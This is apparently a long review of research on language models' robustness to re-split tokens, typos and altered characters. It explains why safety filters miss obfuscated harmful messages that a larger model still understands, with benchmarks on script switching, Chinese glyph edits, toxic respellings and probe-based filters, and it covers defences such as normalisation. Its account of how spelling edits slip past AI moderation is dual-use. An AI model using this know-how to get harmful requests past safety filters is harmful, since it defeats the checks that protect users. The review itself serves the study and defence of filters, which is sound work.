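Zheng and colleagues used two small tests to separate understanding from writing in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model had to repeat a word given in a non-canonical split and correct any typos. The base model did this 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the second, the model was given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word in a non-canonical split, and had to say which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where chance is 50%.

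The base and instruction-tuned models both recognise the word and treat the odd split as bad spelling, but they respond differently. A base model continues a text in the same manner, and badly spelled text is most likely to be followed by more bad spelling. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer fluently however the question is written.

To find out which part of the tuning matters, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model in several ways and measured what share of the words it wrote were common English words. The share was 79% with ordinary instruction tuning and 7% without the template that marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. It was only 18% when they cut plain text in two and labelled the halves as instruction and answer. A plain "Question" and "Answer" layout worked if the model had trained on it. The model apparently needs to learn that the reply is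 a separate turn with its own style.

Someone who judges a base model by its output will conclude that it cannot read re-split text, when the problem may lie mostly in how it writes.

### Following one model through training

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked inside a model while it was learning. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish copies saved at many points in training. Each layer of such a model produces a vector for every token, called its hidden state. Jain and colleagues took programming problems, re-split about half the tokens, and recorded the hidden state h of the last token in the prompt, where the model starts writing its answer. For each layer they computed

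x = h(re-split prompt) − h(canonical prompt)

and then the length of the average x over many re-splits, along with its variance. They did the same for prompts with typos. Here about half of the eligible tokens had one letter doubled or replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard.

For both kinds of change, the average displacement shrank during pretraining in every layer except the last, where it grew. Nobody had trained the model to treat different splits alike, so it seems to have learned this partial invariance from ordinary text.

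The growth in the last layer is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues' layer 32 is just layer 31 after a normalisation step, which divides the vector by its size and multiplies each component by a learned factor. The step adds no new information from the text, so the opposite trends before and after it must come from rescaling. For example, if the vectors in layer 31 got shorter during training, the distances between them would shrink even if their directions differed as much as before. A measure based on the angle between the vectors would be more reliable. Still, the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from layer 32, so a large difference there can change the answer.

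On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, different splits of the same prompt often led the finished model to write structurally different programs. It solved a few tasks only when given a non-canonical split, but on average it failed more often with re-split prompts.

The failure rate on re-split prompts fell in two steps, one early in pretraining and a larger one at the start of instruction tuning. Jain and colleagues infer that invariance emerges mainly through post-training. But the failure rate on canonical prompts fell at the same two points, so much of the second step may just be the model getting better at programming tasks. Together with the word-repetition test, the results fit a simpler account in which the model learns to recognise re-split words during pretraining and to respond sensibly to them during instruction tuning.

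### How pieces become a word again

A likely mechanism is detokenisation, in which the early layers reassemble words from their pieces. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) described it as a lookup in an "inner lexicon". On this view, the model stores representations of whole words and builds up the right one at the position of the word's last token. It has to do this constantly because many ordinary words have no token of their own.

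Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, forced them into two pieces, and compared the hidden state at the second piece with the one the intact word produces. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors near the end of the network, where 1 means the same direction. The split po + or scores 0.91 and evidently becomes "poor", while err + or scores only 0.48, so "error" is largely lost. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time for the highest-scoring fifth of words and 24% of the time for the lowest-scoring fifth.

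These two words end in the same piece, which allows a neat experiment. While the model processes err + or, the experimenter replaces one internal vector at the second position with the corresponding vector from the run on po + or. If the model then behaves as if it had read "poor", the replaced vector carried the missing information. Over 6,409 such pairs, replacing the output of attention in the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. (Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions.) For pairs that share their first piece instead, like fo + lder and fo + od, replacing the attention output closed 1%, but replacing the output of the feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, closed 53%. The steps for "poor" are therefore roughly these:

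1. Up to the second layer, the last position holds only the vector for "or".
2. Attention in the second layer adds a weak signal there that comes from "po".
3. The feed-forward network combines this signal with "or" and moves the vector towards the one for "poor".

Words of up to six pieces work the same way, with the middle positions passing the signal along. Busigin and Pinter found that the positions have the same roles in twelve models from eight families, though in some models the process takes ten layers.

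The model can fail to recover a word even when the split falls at a meaningful boundary. Splitting "advanced" into ad + vanced leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged. Splitting it into advance + d, which better matches the word's grammar, makes the model predict "raft" and "iet", as if the d had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

All these words were spelled correctly, so the experiments show how a model repairs a split. It may repair a wrong letter differently.

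Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the extreme case, in which every word is split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the embedding table and listed the five closest tokens for each position. Their recovery score is the share of the text's canonical tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. If "The doctor is here" has four canonical tokens and three appear, the score is 75%.

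They then tested whether the model uses the recovered words. For a token with the output vector w, they changed the hidden state h at the positions of its characters to

h − (h · w) w

If w has length 1, this removes exactly the part of h that points towards the token. Starting the removal in an early layer lowered accuracy sharply, but starting it in a late layer made almost no difference, apparently because the model had already used the words by then. Blocking attention among the characters of the same word in the first few layers lowered both recovery and accuracy, which agrees with Busigin and Pinter's account of how the pieces combine.

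The recovery score is a poor guide to which model copes best, however. These are the figures for ARC-Easy, another set of science questions.

| Model | Best recovery score | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | 52.8% |

Llama recovers more words than Qwen by this measure but loses fifteen times as many points. Part of the reason is that Llama recovers only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the rest too late to be of use. Qwen's low recovery score remains unexplained. The model may store words in a form that the embedding table doesn't reveal, or it may rely less on whole words. Yang and colleagues say that no single design feature accounts for the differences between model families.

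Model size clearly matters within a model family. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark split into single characters.

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 59% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 31% |
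| Qwen3 4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes below 4 billion parameters. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the strange input or tried to restore it, which suggests the repair happens inside the network. When the text itself contained stray characters, some models did write out a clean version before solving the problem. Telling Qwen3 30B to remove the noise before solving lightly corrupted problems raised its accuracy from 43% to 66%, so its internal repair had been incomplete.

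### Beyond English

Almost all the results above are for English, the language that tokenisers and training data cover best. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the re-splitting test in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The table shows the average relative drop in score.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
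| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, these losses are about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured in English, although the tasks differ. The ranking of the models also depends on the test, since Gemma loses least with random splits and Qwen with single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that short-answer tasks suffer more than multiple-choice ones. This is true on average for Llama and Qwen, but at character level Gemma lost less on the two short-answer tasks (16–18%) than on the four multiple-choice ones (19–27%).

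A re-split text usually has more tokens, so the damage might come from length alone. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with splits no more than 5% longer than the canonical one. Scores went from 88.0% to 87.9% in English, from 86.9% to 86.7% in Chinese and from 80.9% to 81.3% in French, but fell by 5.3 points in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian. The average loss across the 24 languages they list was 2.8 points. The canonical scores appear to be those of Qwen3 8B, which lost 6.5 points with unrestricted random splits, so less than half of the gap remains, although they report that it largely persists. The test also doesn't isolate length, because a split of nearly the same length changes fewer token boundaries.

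Fragmentation explains some of the variation. For each science question, Ghosh and Jyothi predicted whether the model would answer correctly after re-splitting, based on whether it was right with the canonical split and how many tokens per word that split had. In English, the coefficient for tokens per word was −1.11, so one extra token per word would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or about 0.33. Few English questions differ by a full token per word, though, and a difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds by 0.89. The coefficient was similar in Chinese (−0.97) but much weaker in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14).

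A plausible reason is that a word already in several pieces is harder for the model to reassemble, even before anyone re-splits it. But highly fragmented words also tend to be rare, so the model handles them less well anyway, and languages with high fragmentation usually have less training data. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate these causes.

The link must also break down when fragmentation is extreme. Qwen's tokeniser already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so a typical Gujarati sentence in the test had only about 13 valid splits, against roughly 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's tokeniser. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of the main comparison for this reason. On the Gujarati science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score from 54.3% to 52.6% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 56.6%. Gemma gave more correct answers in both conditions, although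 its score fell further. A small drop like Qwen's can simply mean that the text was already split almost as finely as possible.

Larger models did somewhat better here too, with the relative loss on multilingual mathematics falling from 21% for Qwen3 4B to 16% for Qwen3 14B. Fine-tuning on many splits of the same text raised accuracy on both canonical and re-split questions, so the gap between them hardly changed. Models therefore seem to learn to recover from a changed split without being explicitly trained to, and they learn this best in the languages most common in their training data.

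### When the spelling changes too

The typo test should be harder than the re-splitting test, because a typo removes information that splitting the same text into different tokens leaves intact. How much harder depends on how carefully the researchers check that the meaning survives.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, took unusual care to preserve meaning when they altered French questions. They dropped apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), dropped accents ("ecole" for "école") or introduced neighbouring-key typos. They left numbers and essential words unchanged, screened every question with two other language models, and had human reviewers check 236 of the 4,200. At the higher setting, with 5% of words altered for apostrophes and 10% for the other two, six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. Neighbouring-key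 typos reduced accuracy the most. Within each model family, the largest model lost the least accuracy.

Accuracy misses part of the effect, because a model can become less sure of the right answer without changing it. Yu and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The score rose for every model, and the increase was not reliably smaller for larger models. For Qwen3 32B it rose from 0.276 to 0.289, a larger increase than for the 14B model. An application that acts only when the model is confident will be affected before accuracy falls.

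One wrong keystroke can do far more damage in Japanese, because people type the sound of a word in Latin letters and software converts it to Japanese script. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026), typing "sanka" gives 参加 ("participation"), but swapping the last two letters gives 三亜k, which means nothing. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models with up to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapped and replaced keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy. Picking the wrong word with the same sound, typing English words in Japanese mode, and using full-width Latin letters had little effect.

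The harmful errors are the ones a human reader would also struggle with, and some probably destroy the meaning altogether. The other errors may have been harmless partly because of the study's design. A tokeniser that applies NFKC converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, and the wrong-word errors came from a short list of word groups, so many questions contained few words that could be swapped.

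English studies have found much larger losses than the French one. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on general-knowledge questions fell from 82.1% to 74.9% at a typo level of 5%, and to 68.8% when three quarters of the words contained a typo. More than half of the loss occurred at the lowest level. Perhaps many questions depend on one or two key words, and a few typos in those words cause most of the errors.

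Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably repair the damage. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 school mathematics problems. Asking it to reason first raised its score on clean text from 42% to 90%, but it reached only 70% when letters were swapped in 10% of the words. The newest proprietary model in these studies is GPT-5.4, whose losses were described earlier. It was tested on 100 questions from each of four sets, enough to rule out chance as the main explanation for those losses. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and whether its successors do better is an open question.

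A strong score on clean text also doesn't show that a model is robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 1.3 points. The test used 500 examples and one random set of typos, so the factor of nine is very uncertain, though the gap itself probably isn't due to chance. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relation between model size and robustness to typos. On one reasoning benchmark, the mid-sized Phi-4 lost 9.8% while a 1-billion-parameter Llama improved slightly, perhaps because a model that scores close to chance has little accuracy to lose. Two models can therefore recover different amounts of meaning from the same misspelled message, which matters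 when one of them is a filter for the other.

Studies disagree on how much of a typo's damage comes from the new split and how much from the wrong letters. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, splitting the whole text into single characters lowered the score by 13 points in Zhuo and colleagues' test and 16 in Zheng and colleagues'. Typos in a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score by 18 to 28 points in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments but only 1 to 5 in another. Jain and colleagues compared both kinds of change on one model, OLMo-2, which solved more programming tasks from prompts with typos than from re-split ones. However, their typos left the function's name and code untouched, while the re-splitting seems to have covered the whole task text.

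A developer with access to a particular model's token input can find out whether the broken split or the swapped letters caused an error. The test uses the intermediate sequence described earlier, which keeps the broken split but has the correct letters. For GPT-2's tokeniser and the typo "doctro", that sequence is doct + or. If the model answers correctly with doct + or but not with doct + ro, the swapped letters caused the error.

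## Comparing what the filter reads with what the model reads

Many services screen each message with a filter model, which is usually small because it has to check everything quickly. If the filter's score for a message passes a threshold, the service blocks the message. Otherwise, a larger model reads it and writes the reply. The two models often differ in their normalisation steps, tokenisers and training data, so a typo can hide a word from the filter while the larger model still recovers it. The filter has then in effect approved a different message from the one the larger model answers.

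### Four reasons for disagreement

The filter and the model may split the text differently. With the small vocabularies used earlier, a Cyrillic о in "doctor" would make a filter with WordPiece lose the whole word, while a model using byte-pair encoding with byte fallback would still have five of the six letters. Smaller differences between algorithms may also matter, and one claim is that filters with Unigram tokenisers resist edits better.

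The filter and the model may also clean the text differently. If only the filter strips accents, it turns the "résumé" in "Please send your résumé" into "resume", which is also a verb, while the model still gets the noun. Cleaning can also give the filter the easier text, for example when it deletes zero-width spaces that the model's tokeniser keeps.

Even with identical tokens, a small model may fail to put a word back together. In the tests by Zhuo and colleagues described earlier, the smallest Qwen3 model lost 59% of its accuracy when the text was split into single characters, while the largest lost 3%.

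Finally, the filter may have been trained on fewer typos than the model. Tidy, labelled examples contain few, while the web text used to train large models contains a great many. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites work from 2018 in which training on noisy text reduced the harm from misspellings.

A developer who controls both models can test for each cause. Giving both models the filter's cleaned text shows whether cleaning was responsible. The developer can also give the filter the intermediate sequence described earlier (doc + ##tor for a WordPiece filter and the typo "doctro") to see whether the broken split alone makes it fail. Trying a larger filter from the same family shows whether the original lacked capacity, and retraining the original on text with typos shows whether it lacked practice with them.

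### The joint miss rate

The quantity to measure is the share of messages that the filter should stop but misses, and that the model still understands. If a is the filter's miss rate, this joint share is

J = a × (share of the missed messages that the model understands)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 altered messages, the filter misses 400 (40%) and the model misreads 100 (10%). The share that the filter misses and the model reads correctly depends on how many of those 100 messages are among the 400.

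| Overlap of the failures | Missed and understood | Missed, not understood | Caught and understood | Caught, not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 300 | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| As expected by chance | 360 | 40 | 540 | 60 |
| None | 400 | 0 | 500 | 100 |

J is 36% if the failures are independent, and otherwise lies anywhere between 30% and 40%. In general, with b for the share that the model understands,

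max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

The range widens as the model gets weaker. If it understood only 60% of the messages, J could be anything from 0 to 40%, and we could infer very little about J from the two separate rates.

Real failures probably overlap more than chance would predict, because a badly garbled message is hard for any model. That would put J below 36% in this example. But a cause that affects only one model, such as a cleaning step that the other lacks, weakens the overlap. Measuring the overlap requires testing both models on the same messages. Rates from separate studies usually come from different texts and edits, so they don't even give reliable values for a and b.

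Tools for such a test exist. *perturber* returns the same altered text for the same input and random seed, so two teams can test two models on identical messages. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish test set for filters, pairs 900 items with copies that contain 1 to 20 random errors.

The clean versions also have to go through both models, because classifiers often disagree about unaltered text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four filters used on training data with three safety classifiers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. One filter had a kappa of only 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50 with the three classifiers, and the other three filters agreed with them weakly. Suppose the invented filter above also misses 15% of clean messages and the model understands 99% of all clean messages. The joint share is then 14–15% before any edit, and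 the edit adds between 15 and 26 points.

Whether a model understands a message also needs a direct test, such as asking it to write the message out in standard spelling. Whether it complied with the message is a poor substitute. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) tested models on derogatory Bangla words and found that unusual spacing reduced comprehension from 89% to 76%. The models also repeated the words less often, but many of their replies were confused or nonsensical, which showed that they had failed to recognise the words rather than chosen to avoid them. Compliance isn't reliable evidence that a model misunderstood, either, since Geh and colleagues found in 2025 that a model's refusals can depend on how an unchanged string is split.

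### A joint measure for Bangla

Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, came close to measuring J. People write Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with other languages, and the study put 2,049 test prompts into all three forms. Switching between these forms changes the text much more than a typo does, but many Bangla speakers do it every day. The study measured the share of harmful requests that a filter let through and the model complied with. This share is narrower than J because it leaves out requests that a model understands and declines.

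When a model's own classification of the prompt served as the filter, the share of replies to harmful requests that contained substantial help fell by only about five percentage points. The model and its filter shared a tokeniser and weights, so a mismatch between tokenisers can't explain what got through. The drop is not trivial, however, because the share was only 5–22% without the filter.

Filters from outside disagreed about which form was harder. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each one passed as safe.

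| Filter | Bangla script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Of the first three filters, IndicGuard missed the fewest prompts in Bangla script and the most in Latin letters, so choosing a filter by testing only one script would have led to the wrong choice for the other. Llama Guard's small improvement may not be real, because a filter that flags more of everything also misses fewer prompts.

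BanglaShield, the filter that Kabir and colleagues trained on all three forms, is a small model with 237 million parameters. Its scores are high but probably overstate how well it judges safety in general. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test, 576 are customer complaints that the researchers made from product reviews with fixed templates. A filter could score well on this test by learning to recognise those complaints and treating most other prompts as unsafe.

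In Kabir and colleagues' tests, too, a model's confusion could be mistaken for caution. Command A+ rarely complied with harmful requests in Latin letters, apparently because it did not understand the text. It gave a suitable reply to only 25% of Latin-letter prompts that were rude but didn't ask for anything harmful, compared with 71% in Bangla script.

### Altered Chinese characters

The largest matched test of edits to single characters is *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many Chinese characters consist of visible parts. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A writer can split such a character into its parts, as in 力口, or replace the parts with similar-looking symbols from another script. Wang and colleagues altered 980 texts in these two ways and asked twelve models, acting as moderators, to give each clean and altered version one of four labels,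 two harmful and two not.

Across 176,916 pairs, the miss rate for harmful texts rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points, but the models kept only 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the clean text.

The two figures are consistent because some wrong decisions became right. The results for each label imply that the models were correct on 50.3% of the clean texts. Losing 24.3% of those correct decisions would lower accuracy by about 12 points. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, so about 7% of all decisions must have gone from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the text is altered, was therefore at least 19%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same text differently on two occasions, but comparing only the two accuracy figures would still miss most of the instability.

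The models differed greatly in how much they kept. The next table uses a smaller set of 157 texts, with alterations throughout the text.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Correct decisions kept, separated parts | Correct decisions kept, look-alike symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 56.7% | 82.0% | 66.3% |
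| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Each of the last two columns is based on about 100 decisions per model, so gaps of a few points aren't meaningful. The large gaps are real, and neither accuracy on clean text nor model size predicts them. Intern-S1-Pro has a published size of a trillion parameters and Intern-S2 Preview has 35 billion, but the smaller, newer model kept far more of its correct decisions. If a service used GPT-5.4 mini to filter input to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the filter would lose half of its correct decisions on text that the main model handles almost normally.

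Ten of the models also accept images, which allows a rough test of why look-alike symbols did more harm than separated parts in text. Averaged over light and heavy alterations, those ten models kept about 76% of their correct decisions with look-alikes and 83% with separated parts when given text. When given a picture of the same text, they kept 81% with look-alikes and 78% with separated parts. Only the shape matters in a picture, so much of the extra harm in text probably comes from the unfamiliar character codes. Warning the models in the prompt that the text might be altered helped little, raising the share kept by 1.0 to 1.4 points for text input.

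Each model also had to copy out the text as it appeared and then write down the intended message. Wang and colleagues classified each answer by the first step that went wrong, if any. The models failed to copy the text in 24.8% of cases and to recover the message in 12.0%. In another 32.8% they recovered the message but chose the wrong label, and in only 30.4% did they pass every step. These shares depend heavily on how exact a copy has to be, with copying errors ranging from 17% to 34% under different thresholds.

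Many of the errors in the third group (32.8%) have nothing to do with the altered characters, since the models also chose the wrong label for about half of the clean texts. The models chose the right label for about 45% of the altered texts but passed every step on only 30%. In the other 15%, they chose the right label despite miscopying the text or missing the intended message. A correct verdict from a filter is therefore weak evidence that it understood the text.

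Two features of the benchmark weaken these results. Two annotators labelled the texts independently and agreed only at a kappa of 0.33. They later settled their differences, but many of the models' "errors" must still be debatable. In a check that people can still read the altered characters, readers identified 99.1% of 572 forms correctly. However, the published percentages imply that only about 30 of those forms used look-alike symbols, even though such symbols account for half of the evaluations.

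Wang and colleagues don't report J because all twelve models acted as moderators. But one could measure it with their design by treating a small model's label as the filter's decision and a large model's written-out message as the test of understanding, then counting the texts where the label is wrong and the message is right.

### How often real posts use altered spelling

Benchmarks alter every text, so they can't show how much altered spelling a filter will receive in use. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate this for gaming communities on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. They collected 620,045 posts, a little under half from romance game communities and the rest from other gaming communities. They used language models to identify the toxic posts and the words that made them toxic, then sorted the distinct expressions by how they departed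 from plain wording.

| Share of distinct toxic expressions | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% |
| Abbreviations | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Substituted characters | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Emoji | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% |

The third row, which covers characters that sound or look like the originals, accounts for about 200 of the 4,013 distinct expressions on Weibo and 2 of the 606 on Reddit. These are lower bounds, because the count excludes posts that got past the detecting models, and the cleverest respellings are the most likely to get past them. The table also counts each expression once, however often people used it. Of the toxic Weibo posts, 69% contained some kind of variation.

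Zhang and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 4,308 hand-labelled posts, so the bounds on J can be applied to real data. On Weibo, OpenAI's moderation service found 12% of the toxic posts, Google's Perspective API found 58%, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 found 80%. If recognising a post as toxic is taken as a proxy for understanding it, the share of toxic posts that OpenAI's service missed but DeepSeek understood is between 68% and 80%. For Perspective, the share is between 22% and 42%, although Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to suit these same posts.

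Altered spelling can explain only part of this. The services use their own definitions of harmful content, and most of the unusual expressions were slang, which has no standard spelling to restore. A filter that corrected every altered character but recognised none of the slang would still miss a great deal of harmful content in this community. Respelling is still a problem for DeepSeek, the better detector, and replacing words with homophones was among the common causes of its misses.

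### Filters inside the model

A filter can avoid a tokeniser mismatch with the main model by using a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. The probe shares the model's text cleaning, its tokeniser and every layer up to the one it reads. Ordinary typos still weaken it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that about three typos near the end of each message cut the share of malicious messages caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

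The repairs are based on where the damage occurs. A typo shifts the hidden state strongly at its own position, but the shift falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The probe took its input from the last token of the message, which was often right next to a typo.

One repair is to train the probe on messages with random typos. Another is to append a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, so that the probe can take its input from the end of that text, well past any typo. The system then discards the added text, and the model answers the original message.

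| Probe at a single position | Clean messages caught | Messages with typos caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| With the fixed text added | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Out of 1,000 malicious messages with typos, the original probe misses 146, the retrained probe misses 62, and the probe with the added text misses about 14. The added text increases processing time by under 4 milliseconds for a single message and by 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

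A third repair combines the hidden states of all the tokens in the message. Three probes that did this lost at most half a point to typos near the end. With a typo in every second word, the two that could give some tokens more weight than others lost just under 4 points, but the one that averaged all the tokens lost 17, compared with 7 for the original probe.

David and colleagues tested the probes on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and unfamiliar data turned out to be a bigger problem than typos. When tested on datasets left entirely out of training, the single-position probe caught only 39% of malicious messages even without typos, and 47% with the added text. A probe avoids differences in splitting and cleaning, but its training data must still resemble the messages it will classify.

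### Blocking harmless messages

A filter can also block harmless messages because of how people write them. In the Chinese benchmark, false alarms rose by 5.1 points when Wang and colleagues altered the words that decided the label and by 4.8 points when they altered only the surrounding words. The similar increases suggest that the models were flagging the odd spelling itself. Wang and colleagues warn against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography all look unusual.

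Small increases of this kind affect many people, because most messages are harmless. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of what people type into language models contains typing or grammatical errors. Suppose a service gets a million messages, 1% of them are harmful, and 40% of both the harmful and the harmless messages contain errors. (Apart from the 40%, these numbers are invented.) If errors raise the miss rate and the false-alarm rate by five points each, the filter misses 200 more harmful messages and blocks 19,800 more harmless ones.

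Those false alarms probably affect some groups more than others. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports that the services mistook harmless comments for hate speech, including some in dialects such as African American English. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that moderation systems often suppress slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves, and that Black users bear most of the burden. A better tokeniser wouldn't help with this second problem, because it concerns the choice of words.

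There is much less evidence on people who write in a second language or have dyslexia, and there seem to be no published rates of wrongful blocking for either group. Random typos represent their writing poorly, because a dyslexic writer may misspell a word the same way every time and a learner may carry over spellings from a first language. A filter that handles random typos could therefore still wrongly block their messages. Measuring the rate would require real, harmless messages from these writers and corrected copies, to show which messages the filter blocks only in the original spelling.

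## Cleaning the text before it is split

Let c be the program that normalises, or cleans, a message before the tokeniser splits it. If it turns an altered message x′ into the same string as the original x, the tokens and the model's output will be the same too:

if c(x′) = c(x), then f(enc(c(x′))) = f(enc(c(x)))

A system is therefore perfectly robust to any edit that its cleaning program reverses, even if its tokeniser handles typos badly. But no later step can recover a difference that cleaning removes.

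### From Unicode forms to repeated letters

The table lists six altered versions of "doctor", in the order in which a typical program would repair them.

| Altered text | Step that repairs it |
|---|---|
| dｏctor, with a full-width ｏ | Unicode form NFKC |
| "doctor" with a zero-width space after the c | Removal of invisible characters |
| dоctor, with a Cyrillic о | Look-alike table |
| d o c t o r | Spacing repair |
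| doctorrrr | Collapsing of repeated letters |
| doctro | Spelling correction |

Unicode has more than one way to write some characters. The letter é can be a single code point, or an e followed by a separate accent drawn on top of it. The two look the same but may get different tokens. Converting the text to the standard form NFC replaces the pair with the single code point and does very little harm.

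NFKC does the same and also replaces variants that look different but stand for the same basic character, such as full-width letters, superscripts and fractions. It turns the full-width ｏ into an ordinary o but leaves the Cyrillic о unchanged, because Unicode treats that as a separate letter. NFKC can change meaning, since 10⁵ becomes 105 and "1¼ cups" becomes "11/4 cups". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". SentencePiece applies it by default, so a developer may be using it without having chosen to.

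The next step deletes characters that have no visible shape, such as zero-width spaces, soft hyphens and marks that set the writing direction. Some text needs these characters. Persian spelling uses one inside words, and the emoji for a female doctor is a woman and a medical symbol with an invisible joiner between them, so deleting the joiner leaves two pictures. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's security standard, has separate rules for where joiners may appear in identifiers such as web addresses.

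Deleting invisible characters can also run words together. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning program for a detector of machine-written text. In one example, only zero-width spaces separate the words "This", "is" and "a", and the cleaned version has ordinary spaces. But the step described in the paper deletes the zero-width spaces, which would give "Thisisa".

Deleting characters after running NFC can leave the text out of standard form. If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFC can't combine them, and they remain two characters after the space is deleted. The same problem can occur when a program joins two pieces of a message that it cleaned separately. Running NFC again at the end fixes both cases.

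### Look-alike characters

Technical Standard 39 comes with a table of look-alikes and a procedure for comparing strings. The procedure reduces each string to a "skeleton":

1. Separate accents from their letters.
2. Remove the invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with the one that the table lists as its prototype.
4. Separate the accents again, in case step 3 introduced new ones.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The Cyrillic and Latin spellings of "doctor" have the same skeleton, so the table repairs the substitution that NFKC could not.

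However, the skeleton is a poor input for a language model. The table replaces m with rn, the digit 0 with a capital O, and the digit 1 with a small l, so "Room 101" becomes "Roorn lOl". This does no harm when a program only compares two skeletons, but programmers should not display, store or transmit them, according to the documentation of a Perl implementation on MetaCPAN. A cleaning program needs a narrower table, such as one that only replaces Cyrillic and Greek letters with Latin ones.

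The order of the steps matters too. A developer who blogs as paultendo found 31 characters for which the look-alike table and NFKC give different replacements. One is the long s of old books (ſ). If NFKC runs first, "ſaid" becomes "said", but if the full table runs first, it becomes "faid".

Look-alike tables also go out of date. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that future versions will not change the normal form of any text made of existing characters, but new characters can bring new look-alikes. Its *Unicode 18.0.0* adds 13,047 characters and updates the security standard to match. Developers may still come across its older guide, *Unicode Security Considerations*, which nobody has maintained since 2014.

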